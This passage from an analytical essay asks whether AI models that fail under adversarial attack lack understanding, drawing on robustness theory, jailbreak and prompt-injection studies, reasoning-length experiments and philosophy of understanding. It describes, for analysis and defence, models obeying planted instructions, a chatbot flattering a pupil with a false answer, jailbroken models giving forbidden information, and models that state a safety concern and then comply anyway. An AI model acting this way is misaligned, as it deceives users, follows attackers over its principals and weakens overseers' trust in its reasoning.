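The proof starts with one fixed smooth function and examples with random labels. On high-dimensional data a smooth function is almost constant, so it is very unlikely to fit one label from each class, and its chance of fitting all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $m$ parameters can represent roughly $e^m$ noticeably different functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting, $m$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the formula.

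Models could then become accurate at much smaller sizes than they need to become robust, and as they grew, robustness would lag behind accuracy for a long time before catching up. Bubeck and Sellke estimate, in a passage they call highly speculative, that a robust ImageNet classifier needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. By that estimate, the billion-parameter network that Wang, Li and colleagues trained in 2024 would still be too small.

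The law assumes that the model's output varies smoothly with parameters of limited size, that smooth functions are nearly constant on the data, as they are on high-dimensional bell curves, and that the labels contain some noise which the model fits anyway. If a developer stops training before the model fits the noise, the conclusion need not hold. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the data and finds that a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough. Later work, which *Does Order Matter* (2026) summarises, extends the law to the penalties that developers commonly use to train classifiers. Under these assumptions a small model cannot be smooth, but a large one may not be smooth either.

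### What rare errors leave unexplained

These results weaken the critics' argument that a lasting lag points to missing understanding. If we grant that a system can understand pandas and still mislabel one noisy panda in a million, we must also accept that many noisy pandas lie very close to one it mislabels, and that removing most of the remaining errors would barely change this. Among the hundred imaginary systems from earlier, more of those with understanding should then show a lag, so a lag is weaker evidence that understanding is missing. How much weaker is hard to say, because real data fit the theorems' assumptions only loosely.

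The theorems limit how far away the errors can be but don't determine what they look like. A classifier that erred only on blurry animals that might be pandas or bears would satisfy the same bounds as one that calls a clear panda a gibbon. Absurd mistakes also happen without attacks. Ford and colleagues collected unaltered test pictures that an accurate classifier got wrong, though they judged that no person would.

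Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer an explanation based on what the networks have learned. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90 percent confident that it showed, for example, a cat. For an ordinary network, the resulting images still looked like noise and varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10 by the same measure. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had narrower categories. Images made with the most robust network still varied in about 250 dimensions, but a few were recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

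The comparison with people is rough. The search starts from noise and stops at the first success, so it favours noisy images, and a collection of photographs covers only part of what people would call a cat. Even so, a network that confidently labels noise "cat" has a far looser category than people do. This looseness is better evidence for the critics than the lag is, because it does not follow from the mathematics of rare errors.

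It is also unclear why people seem less exposed. The Gaussian bound applies to anything that gives each picture a fixed answer, so a person who always misnamed the same one in a million noisy panda pictures would have errors just as close to the original. People may make no such errors, in which case the bound sets no limit. Or their errors may not be fixed, since someone who misnames a picture in a moment of inattention will probably get it right the next time. An attacker would then have no stable error to find.

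*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) treats human vision as proof that robust classifiers exist, and shows that they can exist only where the data are concentrated in small regions. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that people ignore fragile clues, which may be why models outperform people on some benchmarks. If so, people gain some of their robustness by giving up accuracy that models keep.

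## Whether an attacked model knew better

The mathematics of rare errors explains why attackers can usually find a failure, but not what kind of failure it is. A language model that goes wrong under attack may have failed to understand its input, or it may have understood everything that mattered and still done the wrong thing, as people do when they are flustered or too eager to please. Only some of these failures are therefore evidence that the model lacks understanding.

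### Three ways to go wrong

Sometimes a model misreads its input. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* gives the example of a photograph that researchers had altered to mislead AI models. It showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The model InternVL 3.5 mentioned the snout four times in its written reasoning but concluded that there wasn't one, and got the answer wrong.

A model can also read a text correctly but misjudge who has the authority to give instructions. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with simple arithmetic. They told the model to ignore everything in a marked passage, where an attacker could write anything, such as a claim that the right answer is 42. A model that answers 42 when the user asks for 66 × 53 has followed the attacker instead of the user.

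A model can also give the wrong priority to conflicting aims. Suppose an anxious pupil begs a chatbot to agree that 7 × 8 is 54, and the chatbot does so to cheer him up. It has read the question properly, knows who is asking, and would have told anyone else that the answer is 56, but it has put being pleasant ahead of being honest.

The weevil case is the clearest failure of understanding, or at least of the perception that understanding depends on, because the model did not recognise this weevil, whatever it knows about weevils in general. The model that answers 42 can multiply, so it understands the arithmetic, but it has misunderstood its situation, particularly who it should listen to. The chatbot that humours the pupil need not have misunderstood anything, since people who tell white lies know the truth.

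The wrong answer alone rarely shows which of these happened, and jailbreaks are just as ambiguous. A model might answer 42 because it lost track of where the marked passage ended, because it mistook the attacker for its user, or because it recognised the attacker but gave in to an insistent tone.

### What a jailbroken model still knows

UK AISI reports that its jailbreaks extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The attack therefore leaves the model's knowledge of chemistry or biology intact. Unlike a fooled image classifier, which gives a wrong answer, a jailbroken chatbot often gives a correct answer that it should have withheld.

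AISI's experts were looking for jailbreaks that leave accuracy intact, so the finding does not show that every successful jailbreak does. But they found one for every system they tested, which would be surprising if bypassing a refusal usually damaged the model's knowledge. The finding also covers only knowledge of the subject, and a model that knows a great deal of chemistry may still not know what the person asking about it intends to do.

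*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) had already distinguished attacks that bring out unsafe capabilities from attacks that cause errors. It gives two explanations for why safety training fails. One is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two aims against the third. The other is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from far more varied text than its safety training covers, so it may be able to answer requests in unusual formats that it never learned to refuse.

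Wei and colleagues then built attacks based on these principles and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96 percent of the harmful requests, including all 32 from the companies' own safety testing. To test their explanation, the team reversed the instructions in one attack on GPT-4 so that obeying them no longer conflicted with refusing, and the attack failed on every request.

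Those success rates are out of date, since the Claude models of 2026 almost always resist attacks that merely disguise a request. The paper's argument about model size has held up better. A larger model trained towards the same conflicting aims still has the conflict, and it may understand more formats that its safety training didn't cover. This argument would lead us to expect the weak correlation that AISI later found between capability and robustness.

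When a model fails because of competing objectives, the problem is which objective it puts first, so it may have understood the request perfectly. Mismatched generalisation is harder to classify. The model understands the request well enough to answer it, but doesn't treat it as the kind of request it should refuse. It seems to have learned to refuse in familiar cases without understanding the purpose of the rule.

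### Norms without deliberation

The philosopher Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that the most persistent attacks exploit conflicts between norms. Developers usually want a chatbot to be helpful, honest and harmless, and it sometimes cannot be all three. People face such conflicts constantly. In an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, someone can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise. Keeping promises is a real duty, but anyone who weighs the two will see that preventing the accident matters more.

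Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive responses from slow, reflective thinking that can overrule them. Millière argues that training a chatbot on people's preferences between answers produces only something like the intuitive responses, and he calls this alignment shallow. The model acquires tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain prompts. When two tendencies conflict, the model follows the one that the wording triggers more strongly, because it has no further process for weighing them.

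People fall for similar tricks. A caller who claims to be a colleague with an urgent deadline can talk an employee into giving access to confidential files, especially if the employee is stressed or overworked. Few people would conclude from this that the employee doesn't know what "confidential" means. Millière argues that people are still far more resistant than language models because they can step back and think when the stakes are high. This is plausible, but he infers it from separate research on people and models, not from an experiment that tests both with the same attacks.

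An anonymous referee suggested to Millière a simpler diagnosis, that the model may understand the situation poorly. One famous attack, which ChatGPT had learned to resist by the time he wrote, hid a request for dangerous information in an absurd story about somebody's grandmother. Anyone who understands grandmothers, bedtime stories and weapons can see the ruse. A model that cannot may have memorised facts about each of them without connecting those facts, and becoming better at weighing norms would not fix that.

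Millière replies that many attacks use believable stories. A pupil might ask for help preparing for a school debate on a hateful motion. Even if the pupil is telling the truth, helping conflicts with the aim of not writing hateful material. A model that helps a truthful pupil can't have failed by missing a lie. He also points out that models can recognise the grandmother story as odd when asked about it directly, and that a far-fetched story alone is generally not enough to make an attack work.

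The debate example is convincing, but the point about direct questions is less so. Suppose someone can explain how email scams work, yet replies to every scam email he receives. He knows plenty about scams, but understanding a situation includes applying what one knows to it without a hint. The referee is right that a model which misses a transparent pretext has, on that occasion, failed to understand the situation. This failure is much narrower than not understanding language or chemistry, and it doesn't show whether the model was unable to see through the pretext or just didn't stop to consider it.

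### More time to think

One way to test whether an attacked model knew better is to let it reason for longer. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them write more. Like cropping an attacked picture, this removes a possible obstacle, here too little reasoning, without teaching the model anything about the attack. If the model then answers correctly, it already had the competence and was not using it.

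Long reasoning can also produce answers that a model could not have given immediately, just as paper and pencil help people with long division. But someone who can do long division on paper without a further lesson already knows how to do it. If the model still answers wrongly after long reasoning, haste was not the only obstacle, if it was one at all, and that defence of the model fails.

Zaremba and colleagues, at OpenAI, ran this test on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them to resist the attacks. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. In one case, a model read a long series of examples that all gave the answer as 42. It considered giving that answer, noted that the examples were inside the passage it had to ignore, and worked out that 66 × 53 is 3,498.

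Longer reasoning also stopped most attacks that planted instructions in web pages. Human attackers trying to get o1-preview to break its content rules needed an average of 11 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Attacks that had worked at other levels succeeded 36 percent of the time at the lowest level and 19 percent at the highest.

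So when these models misjudged authority, they could often have judged it correctly. The tests made this fairly easy. In the arithmetic tests, the model had an explicit rule about what to ignore, and it was always clear what counted as breaking it. Zaremba and colleagues say that for a model to respond safely, it must be able to tell the parts of its input apart, and there must be rules that it knows and can apply to unfamiliar cases. They found that extra reasoning helps with applying the rules, but they make no claim about the other requirements.

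One result supports the idea that obeying an attacker also takes some understanding. In some tests, the attacker wanted the model to multiply its correct answer by seven. With very little reasoning, the models often failed to do this, apparently because they had not worked out what the attacker wanted. As reasoning increased, the attack succeeded more often at first, then less often. The models seem to have become able to follow the instruction before they could recognize that they shouldn't.

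Extra reasoning did not always help. An automated attacker that reworded requests for harmful information kept succeeding no matter how long the models reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the policies and in the scoring. The attacker often found a wording with no obvious harmful purpose, and answering it did not clearly break the rules. Longer reasoning cannot remove ambiguity from the rules, so this exception is weak evidence about the models' understanding.

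A more puzzling exception is that, among runs with the same reasoning setting, the 5 percent with the longest reasoning usually failed more often than typical runs. The team suspects that the models had got stuck in unproductive loops. The attacks may also have confused the models first, causing them to reason for unusually long.

### When the model misreads a picture

Extra reasoning helped much less against altered pictures. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, attacks on a version of o1 that accepts images succeeded 46 percent of the time, and 39 percent with the most reasoning that Zaremba and colleagues tried. The paper proposes that reasoning helps more when training has prepared a model for inputs like the attacked one. The table shows how three related models did on 200 altered photographs, each with 30 possible answers, when answering either at once or after reasoning.

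| Model | Adversarial training | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On the unaltered versions, reasoning helped all three by about 10 points or slightly more. On the altered ones, it helped the model without adversarial training least, but the difference is small, with gains of 13, 19 and 22 photographs. Two much larger models without adversarial training, tested on a harder version with 1,000 possible answers, fit the pattern better. With reasoning, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B got one more photograph right and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B got ten more.

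A different experiment gives clearer support. As a simpler substitute for reasoning, the team repeated a reminder in the prompt that contradicted what the attacker wanted the model to say. They then counted the steps an attacker with full access to the model needed to change its answer. Adding five reminders raised the number from 25 to 63 for the heavily trained model, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the one without adversarial training.

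The weevil example shows why this might be. When the team adversarially trained the part of InternVL 3.5 that processes images, the model's reasoning returned to the snout 28 times. The original model had the same ability to reason, but it had to work from a distorted description of the picture, so reasoning for longer might have helped little.

So haste doesn't explain most of the misread pictures well, and the improvement after retraining may reflect a new ability. But the failure seems to be mostly in the model's visual perception, with its knowledge of weevils and its ability to reason about them largely unaffected.

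### When attackers can read the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on twelve freely available models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* and found much the same pattern. QwQ-32B ignored about 35 percent of the instructions planted in its input when it reasoned for 100 tokens, and about 75 percent when it reasoned for 16,000. The share of attempts in which it kept a secret that users tried to extract also rose, from about 60 percent to 80 percent. As before, longer reasoning made little difference to whether models refused harmful requests.

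When the team scored the reasoning itself, regardless of the final answer, longer reasoning made models less robust instead of more. As the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, its robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent. Part of the drop arises because longer reasoning gives the model more chances to fail, as repeated attempts do. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing something forbidden, the chance that at least one does is 1 percent after 100 tokens and 80 percent after 16,000.

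What such a failure shows about a model's understanding depends largely on what the model did. A model that considers a planted instruction and then rejects it may fail this test, even though it did what it should. Wu and colleagues accept that the reversal matters less in practice for prompt injection. A leaked password is more serious, because anyone who can read the reasoning can use the password. Even then, the model may have had no way of knowing that someone else would read its reasoning.

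Unsafe actions taken in the middle of reasoning are harder to excuse, because the model cannot take them back. Wu and colleagues told models that they could use outside tools while they reasoned, and recorded whether planted instructions got them to do something unsafe. One of Microsoft's Phi-4 models avoided this every time with 100 tokens of reasoning, but only about 87 percent of the time with 8,000. This suggests that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make such a mistake, though the result is preliminary because the tools were imaginary.

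### Failing to notice and complying anyway

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, February 2026) comes closer to separating a lack of understanding from a wrong priority. The researchers tested whether models refuse a harmful aim that isn't stated outright and that they can infer only by combining information from different parts of a text. They sorted the responses of OpenAI's freely available GPT-oss-20b by reading its reasoning.

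| Reasoning effort | Safe response | Did not recognise the harm | Warned of the harm but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

The model could put the pieces together, since it worked out the aim every time in texts of the same length whose pieces added up to something harmless. At low effort, it mostly failed to notice that the aim was harmful, which is a failure to understand the situation. Going from low to high effort reduced these failures by 82 percent, so in most of them the model had the ability to recognise the harm but wasn't using it. Cases where it complied but added a warning fell only by half, because a model that has already recognised the harm has less to gain from thinking about it again.

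These categories depend on what the model wrote, but written reasoning may not reliably show what produced an answer. Millière found that DeepSeek's R1 sometimes mentioned a safety concern in its reasoning and then supplied the harmful material anyway, as if the concern had no influence.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) measured that influence in four freely available reasoning models, including GPT-oss-20b. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with 76 to 88 percent accuracy, weighting refusals and compliance equally. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed.

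Between 15 and 34 percent of the models' chains of reasoning switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Ri and colleagues tested whether these switches mattered by cutting the reasoning off before and after each one and sampling 100 answers from each point. Between 71 and 92 percent of the switches had no detectable effect. Reasoning changed the usual response to at most 30 percent of prompts, and it made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models became more likely to comply, and GPT-oss-20b became more likely to refuse.

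This is good evidence, at least for models of moderate size, for Millière's claim that models can appear to deliberate without deliberating much. It is less clear that an early decision is thoughtless. People delete most scam emails at a glance and are usually right. Ri and colleagues make a similar allowance for requests that are plainly harmful or plainly harmless.

Ri and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Fu and colleagues, who found that more reasoning greatly changed the behaviour of the same model, GPT-oss-20b. The most likely explanation is that the model in Fu and colleagues' test had to work out the harmful aim, which was not stated anywhere. Earlier research that Ri and colleagues discuss found the same contrast in ordinary problems. The answer can often be predicted from a model's internal state before the reasoning starts on easy questions, but much less often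 on hard ones.

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) fits this explanation. It asked Gemini, Claude and GPT models whether a prompt was an attack, and all of them did slightly or considerably better without extra reasoning. The question had already alerted them to the danger, so there was less for reasoning to uncover. The models were allowed only a little reasoning, so this is a weak test of what longer reasoning could do.

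The content of a model's reasoning matters as well as its length. *RAPO* (2026) measured the share of each model's reasoning that concerned safety and found that it shrank as attacks became more complex. A model can use thousands of tokens on how to carry out a request and hardly any on whether it should. So if more reasoning fails to bring back a refusal, the model may be unable to recognise the problem, or the extra reasoning may have been about something else. To tell these apart, researchers would have to direct the model's attention to the problem without giving away the answer.

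## Which concepts of understanding fit the evidence

People can agree on everything an attacked model had learned and still disagree about whether it understood, because they mean different things by "understand". KataGo plays Go better than any human, but it misjudges ring-shaped groups of stones that a beginner could handle. Whether it understands Go depends on what understanding requires, and the table compares five answers to that question.

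| What understanding requires | A system strong on average but weak under attack | People | What a robustness lag shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good performance on typical cases | Understands | Understand whatever they are good at | Nothing |
| Good performance and almost no ridiculous answers | Understands, unless attacks make up a noticeable share of its inputs | Usually understand | Weak evidence that understanding is absent |
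| Right answers under every change that preserves meaning | Does not understand | Understand almost nothing | Strong evidence, though one failure is already enough |
| The right internal representations | Unclear until someone looks inside | Get the benefit of the doubt | Weak evidence |
| Enough connected knowledge for the task, as a matter of degree | Understands in part, and less where attacks succeed | Understand in part | Weak evidence about understanding in general, stronger evidence of a local shortfall |

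### Good performance on typical cases

Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, call a system's understanding of a task "functional" if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert. They offer this as one of two working definitions, not as the correct one. By this standard, chess programs understand chess and KataGo understands Go. KataGo's losses to ring strategies would count against its understanding only if they were common enough to bring its overall record below an expert's. Under this definition, a lag between capability and robustness is not evidence against understanding.

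The expert threshold is too high for people, since by that standard most people who play chess every week don't understand chess. A lower threshold would fix that. The definition also doesn't account for how a system gets its results, which is harder to fix. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. It would do well on any typical test, but hardly anyone thinks it would understand the conversation.

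Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that a real machine has finite memory, but there are infinitely many meaningful texts, so a lookup table must fail on some of them. Likewise, if a system relies on a spurious correlation, there must be inputs where the correlation is missing, and the system will fail on them. This is a good reply for the imaginary chatbot in their paper, which excels on every possible test. It helps less with real systems, which need only do well on typical inputs to meet the definition, because the inputs that would expose a shortcut may be so rare that no typical test includes them.

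Critics who find an input that defeats a system cannot conclude from this alone that the system was using a shortcut. Some input will defeat any system that uses a shortcut, but a system can also fail because its internal features overlap or because it had too little time to reason.

The paper's other definition requires consciousness as well as expert performance. Adversarial attacks provide no evidence about consciousness, or about the felt experience that Garrido-Merchán and Blanco require.

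### Almost no ridiculous answers

People often judge understanding by the kind of mistakes someone makes. A pupil who puts the Battle of Hastings in 1067 may know a lot of history, while one who says that Napoleon won it probably doesn't. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) turns this into a formal test. A domain consists of a set of questions, the probability that each one comes up, the possible answers and a score from 0 to 1 for each answer to each question. An answer that scores 0 is ridiculous. "I don't know" is also a possible answer, and it scores well on an unsolved problem and badly on 1 + 1.

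Let $q$ be a question drawn at random from the domain and $S(q)$ the score of the system's answer. With the thresholds that Leyton-Brown and Shoham use as examples, the system understands the domain if

$$E\,[\,S(q)\,] \ge 0.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,[\,S(q) = 0\,] \le 0.001$$

A system that averages 0.8 passes if all its errors are near misses, but one that averages 0.95 fails if it gives a ridiculous answer to one question in a hundred.

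Leyton-Brown and Shoham decided not to forbid ridiculous answers altogether, because no finite test could confirm that a system never gives one, and because we readily say that other people understand a subject despite occasional lapses.

Nobody can ask every question in a large domain, so the test relies on random samples. If the true rate of ridiculous answers is $r$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent questions is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that remains plausible, with 95 percent confidence, after a perfect run:

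$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Questions without a ridiculous answer | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Showing that a system meets the 0.1 percent threshold therefore takes about 3,000 questions, which is more than any school exam has. A pupil who answers 50 questions without saying anything absurd has shown only that her rate of absurd answers is probably below 5.8 percent, and her teacher relies on the assumption that she is like other pupils. Machines can take longer tests, but if a person must judge each answer for \$10, a test of 10,000 questions costs \$100,000.

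Explanations can shorten the test. Suppose half the questions in a domain are about multiplication and half about literature, and the system states a correct procedure for multiplying. An examiner who accepts the procedure can use all the remaining questions on literature, which roughly halves the limit on ridiculous answers. This assumes that the system always uses the procedure it states. In Marcus's example, ChatGPT explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight and then made that move, which is a reason to doubt the assumption.

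A clean run of 3,000 random questions provides very little evidence about what an attacker could find. In a domain of a billion equally likely questions, a rate of 0.1 percent still allows a million ridiculous answers. If only one question in a million produced one, a random test of 3,000 would miss the fault 99.7 percent of the time. The system would rightly pass, because its rate is far below the threshold. But an attacker does not draw questions at random, and a search that uses the system's own parameters can find the fault almost directly. A system can therefore meet this definition comfortably and still be easy to break.

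It matters, then, whether attacked inputs belong to the domain. Leyton-Brown and Shoham include natural rephrasings of a question, and they let examiners weight questions by importance or difficulty as well as by how often they come up. A stray remark about sleeping cats might count as natural. A pattern of pixel noise that no camera would ever produce probably does not. Suppose attacked questions make up a share $w$ of the domain, and attacks produce ridiculous answers 70 percent of the time. Even if the system never slips otherwise, it passes only if

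$$0.7\,w \le 0.001$$

so attacks can be at most one question in 700. A model that helps with homework might pass, while the same model fails when its job is to read email from strangers.

Under this definition, a lag in robustness behind capability is only weak evidence against understanding, because the lag can come entirely from inputs outside the domain. It is still some evidence, since an attack may reveal a kind of mistake that the model also makes without one. Ford and colleagues found absurd errors on unaltered photographs too.

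Leyton-Brown and Shoham's 2024 conclusion that language models did not understand any nontrivial domain is out of date. They illustrated it with a ChatGPT session from November 2023, in which the model muddled the order of three events. For a domain made up of open problems, they suggest judging a system by its best answer instead of its average. They agree with Scott Aaronson that anyone who settled P versus NP would need no further evidence of understanding the theory of computing. P versus NP is still open, but in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released computer-checked AI proofs of its algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, and these are similar evidence in the models' favour.

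### Right answers under every harmless change

The strictest standard is the perfect tracker from the critics' argument, whose answer changes only when the meaning of the input does. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) quotes Goodfellow and colleagues' comparison of a classifier to a Potemkin village, which "is exposed as fake" at improbable points. If one such point is enough to expose it, understanding requires perfection, and a single successful attack shows that a model lacks it, whatever the trend across models.

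Almost no one would meet this standard. A bookkeeper who gets 9,999 sums in 10,000 right has about one chance in 22,000 of doing 100,000 sums without a mistake. A pocket calculator meets it, at least for numbers that fit on its display, but few people think it understands addition better than the bookkeeper does.

Philosophers who study knowledge have run into the same difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* rejects the rule that someone understands a subject only if all of their beliefs about it are true, because an expert who was wrong about one minor detail would then not understand her own field.

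A critic could say that the bookkeeper's mistakes are only slips, which she would correct on a second look. Understanding might require that she be *able* to give the right answer under every harmless change, given time and attention. That standard is more sensible, but it would have to apply to machines too, and some attacked models do recover when they reason for longer. A successful attack would then not settle whether a system understands, because the system might still have had the means to get the answer right.

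The Potemkin comparison itself suggests a less strict concept of understanding. A real town with one false front is not a Potemkin village. To show that a town is one, a visitor would have to find that most of its buildings have nothing behind them, so identifying the worst building is not enough.

### The right internal representations

Moore distinguishes three views of what understanding human language is: an absolute mapping from words to meanings, reliable communication, or forming an internal representation similar to the one the speaker intended. He argues that reliability is necessary for understanding, that similar representations are sufficient, and that a mapping is neither necessary nor sufficient. Someone who unthinkingly blurts out the right answer has not understood the question.

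People rarely check each other's representations. In Moore's example, Alisha texts Bowen that she is unhappy, and he asks why. She does not need to check how he represents her message, because she assumes that his mind works much like hers. Moore thinks we cannot assume this about a language model, so we have to check its representations.

Researchers can now examine some of what happens inside language models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) sorts their findings into three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when a single internal feature covers the many ways a thing can appear. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it links such features into facts and keeps track of changes, and principled understanding when it replaces separate facts with a compact procedure that generates them.

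A feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet illustrates the first level. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and it was most active only when the bridge was present. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it *was* the bridge. This last test matters most because it shows that the feature affects what the model does, which a correlation with the bridge alone would not show.

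Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, reached the second level. Researchers could read the state of the whole board from its internal activity. When they changed a disc in that internal board, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Yet it seemed to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were good enough by then.

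The third concept fits a network that learned addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113, so 55 + 71 = 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new sums. Much later in training, it suddenly got nearly all of them right. Researchers disabled parts of the network at different stages and found that it had formed a general method, which treats numbers as rotations, while it was still doing badly on new sums. Its scores rose as training removed the memorised answers.

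This is awkward for Moore. If the right representations are sufficient for understanding, and understanding requires reliability, then anything with the right representations must be reliable. The adding network had the right representations but was unreliable, so either such representations are not sufficient or understanding can be unreliable. Beckmann and Queloz take a view close to the second, describing language models as a "motley mix" in which memorised text and shallow rules of thumb sometimes override sound circuits. For example, models contain a circuit that follows the logic of an argument whatever its subject, but they are still less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are absurd, such as "All vegetations are institutions", because other circuits respond to the content.

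An example with invented numbers shows how an attack could exploit this. Suppose a model adds up the support for each answer and gives the one with the highest total. On an ordinary question, a sound circuit adds 3 points to the right answer and various rules of thumb add 1 more. Under attack, the sound circuit still adds 3 points to the right answer, but the rules of thumb add 4 to a wrong one. The wrong answer wins 4 to 3, even though the model represents the question as well as before.

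A model may answer wrongly under attack because it lacks the relevant representation, because the altered input failed to activate it, or because other mechanisms, such as rules of thumb, overrode it. The error alone therefore does not show that the representation is missing. To identify the cause, researchers can compare the model's internal activity on the original and attacked inputs, then switch off the suspected rules of thumb and see whether the right answer returns.

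An attack can nevertheless show that a representation is less specific than it seemed. The bridge feature looked specific to the bridge on the inputs that researchers examined. If an attacker found meaningless noise that activated it just as strongly, the feature would cover more than the bridge, much as some image classifiers label pictures that look like static as "cat". This would not show that the feature represents nothing. On one theory that Beckmann and Queloz discuss, training gives an internal state the function of representing a particular thing, and activation by something else counts as an error only because the state has that function.

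Robustness could lag behind capability both in models that mix sound circuits with rules of thumb and in models that have only rules of thumb, so the lag does little to tell them apart. Evidence from inside the model is much better, but it is still patchy. The adding network and Othello-GPT are tiny, and researchers disagree about how reliably the usual tools find a large model's real features.

People use rules of thumb too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from models in being able to override them and look for a few principles that explain a lot. They conclude that even a model with real understanding does not deserve the trust we would give a person, since we cannot tell from a good score which of its mechanisms produced it. This sensibly separates whether a model understands from whether we can trust it, two questions that are often confused when interpreting attacks. A sound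 circuit may be a form of understanding even if other mechanisms override it too often for us to depend on it.

### Degrees and domains

Under all these definitions, a system either understands or it doesn't. Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, thinks philosophers went wrong by starting with a minimum threshold, which they tend to set too high. He starts instead with the best possible understanding, that of someone who knows everything about a subject and whose beliefs are connected in the way the facts are. Everyone else understands the subject to the degree that they come close to that.

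Understanding depends as much on connecting facts as on knowing them. Kelp imagines someone who knows that a drop of liquid turned a piece of litmus paper red, that only acids do this, that the liquid was an acid, and that this is why the paper changed colour. He learned each fact from a different person in a different language and has never put them together, so he understands very little despite knowing all the facts.

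According to Kelp, to say without qualification that someone "understands" a subject is to say that they know enough about it for the task at hand. A child may understand the geography of Scotland when primary-school teachers are discussing an exam, but not when a committee is choosing a professor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to this kind of view, that a more demanding setting is a reason to credit someone with less understanding rather than none. On both views, the useful question is how much the child understands.

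The philosopher Alison Hills breaks understanding into abilities that a person can have to varying degrees. According to the encyclopedia, she lists six for understanding why something is so: following someone else's explanation, giving it in one's own words, drawing the conclusion from the reason, supplying the reason for the conclusion, and doing each of the last two in similar cases.

Hills's list of abilities helps to describe what goes wrong under attack. KataGo cannot explain anything in words, so on a strict reading it does not understand why a group of stones is lost. It draws the right conclusion in most positions but fails to do so in similar positions with rings. ChatGPT had the opposite problem in Marcus's chess example, where it could state the rule but did not apply it. Most attacks on a system's answers, like the rings, test whether a correct judgement carries over to a similar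 case. A failure on such a test leaves the other abilities largely untested.

Wilkenfeld's *Muddy understanding* (2017) likewise treats accuracy and ability as separate scales for judging understanding. A model could have an accurate picture of a subject but be poor at using it when someone tries to mislead it.

In the earlier example, a system answered 95 percent of ordinary questions and 30 percent of attacked ones correctly, and its successor answered 99 and 40 percent correctly. If these scores reflect understanding at all, the successor understands more, even though its accuracy on attacked questions still lags. That lag gives little reason to call the gains fake, and is better evidence that understanding is behind in a particular area. If models keep improving at chemistry but still obey instructions planted in an email, that suggests they understand chemistry better than they understand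 whose instructions they should follow.

A critic can still insist that some errors matter more than others. The encyclopedia describes the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig's view that someone can understand a subject while holding false beliefs about its details, but not about its central points. Capture is central to Go, so a mistake about which groups are safe seems worse than a mistake in counting the final score. But according to the encyclopedia, nobody has explained what makes a belief central, and on this view one central error would rule out any understanding of even a very large subject. That conclusion is hard to accept about KataGo, the strongest Go player in the world, and it is easier to say that its mistake about safe groups lowers its degree of understanding more than a peripheral error would.

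Treating understanding as a matter of degree may make it too easy to say that a system understands a little. Another problem is that Kelp's scale measures knowledge, and whether a machine can know anything is part of the dispute. Someone who thinks language models have no knowledge will put them at zero, however well they withstand adversarial attacks, so the scale is useful only to people who already accept that a machine could know something.

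### Refinement or moving the goalposts

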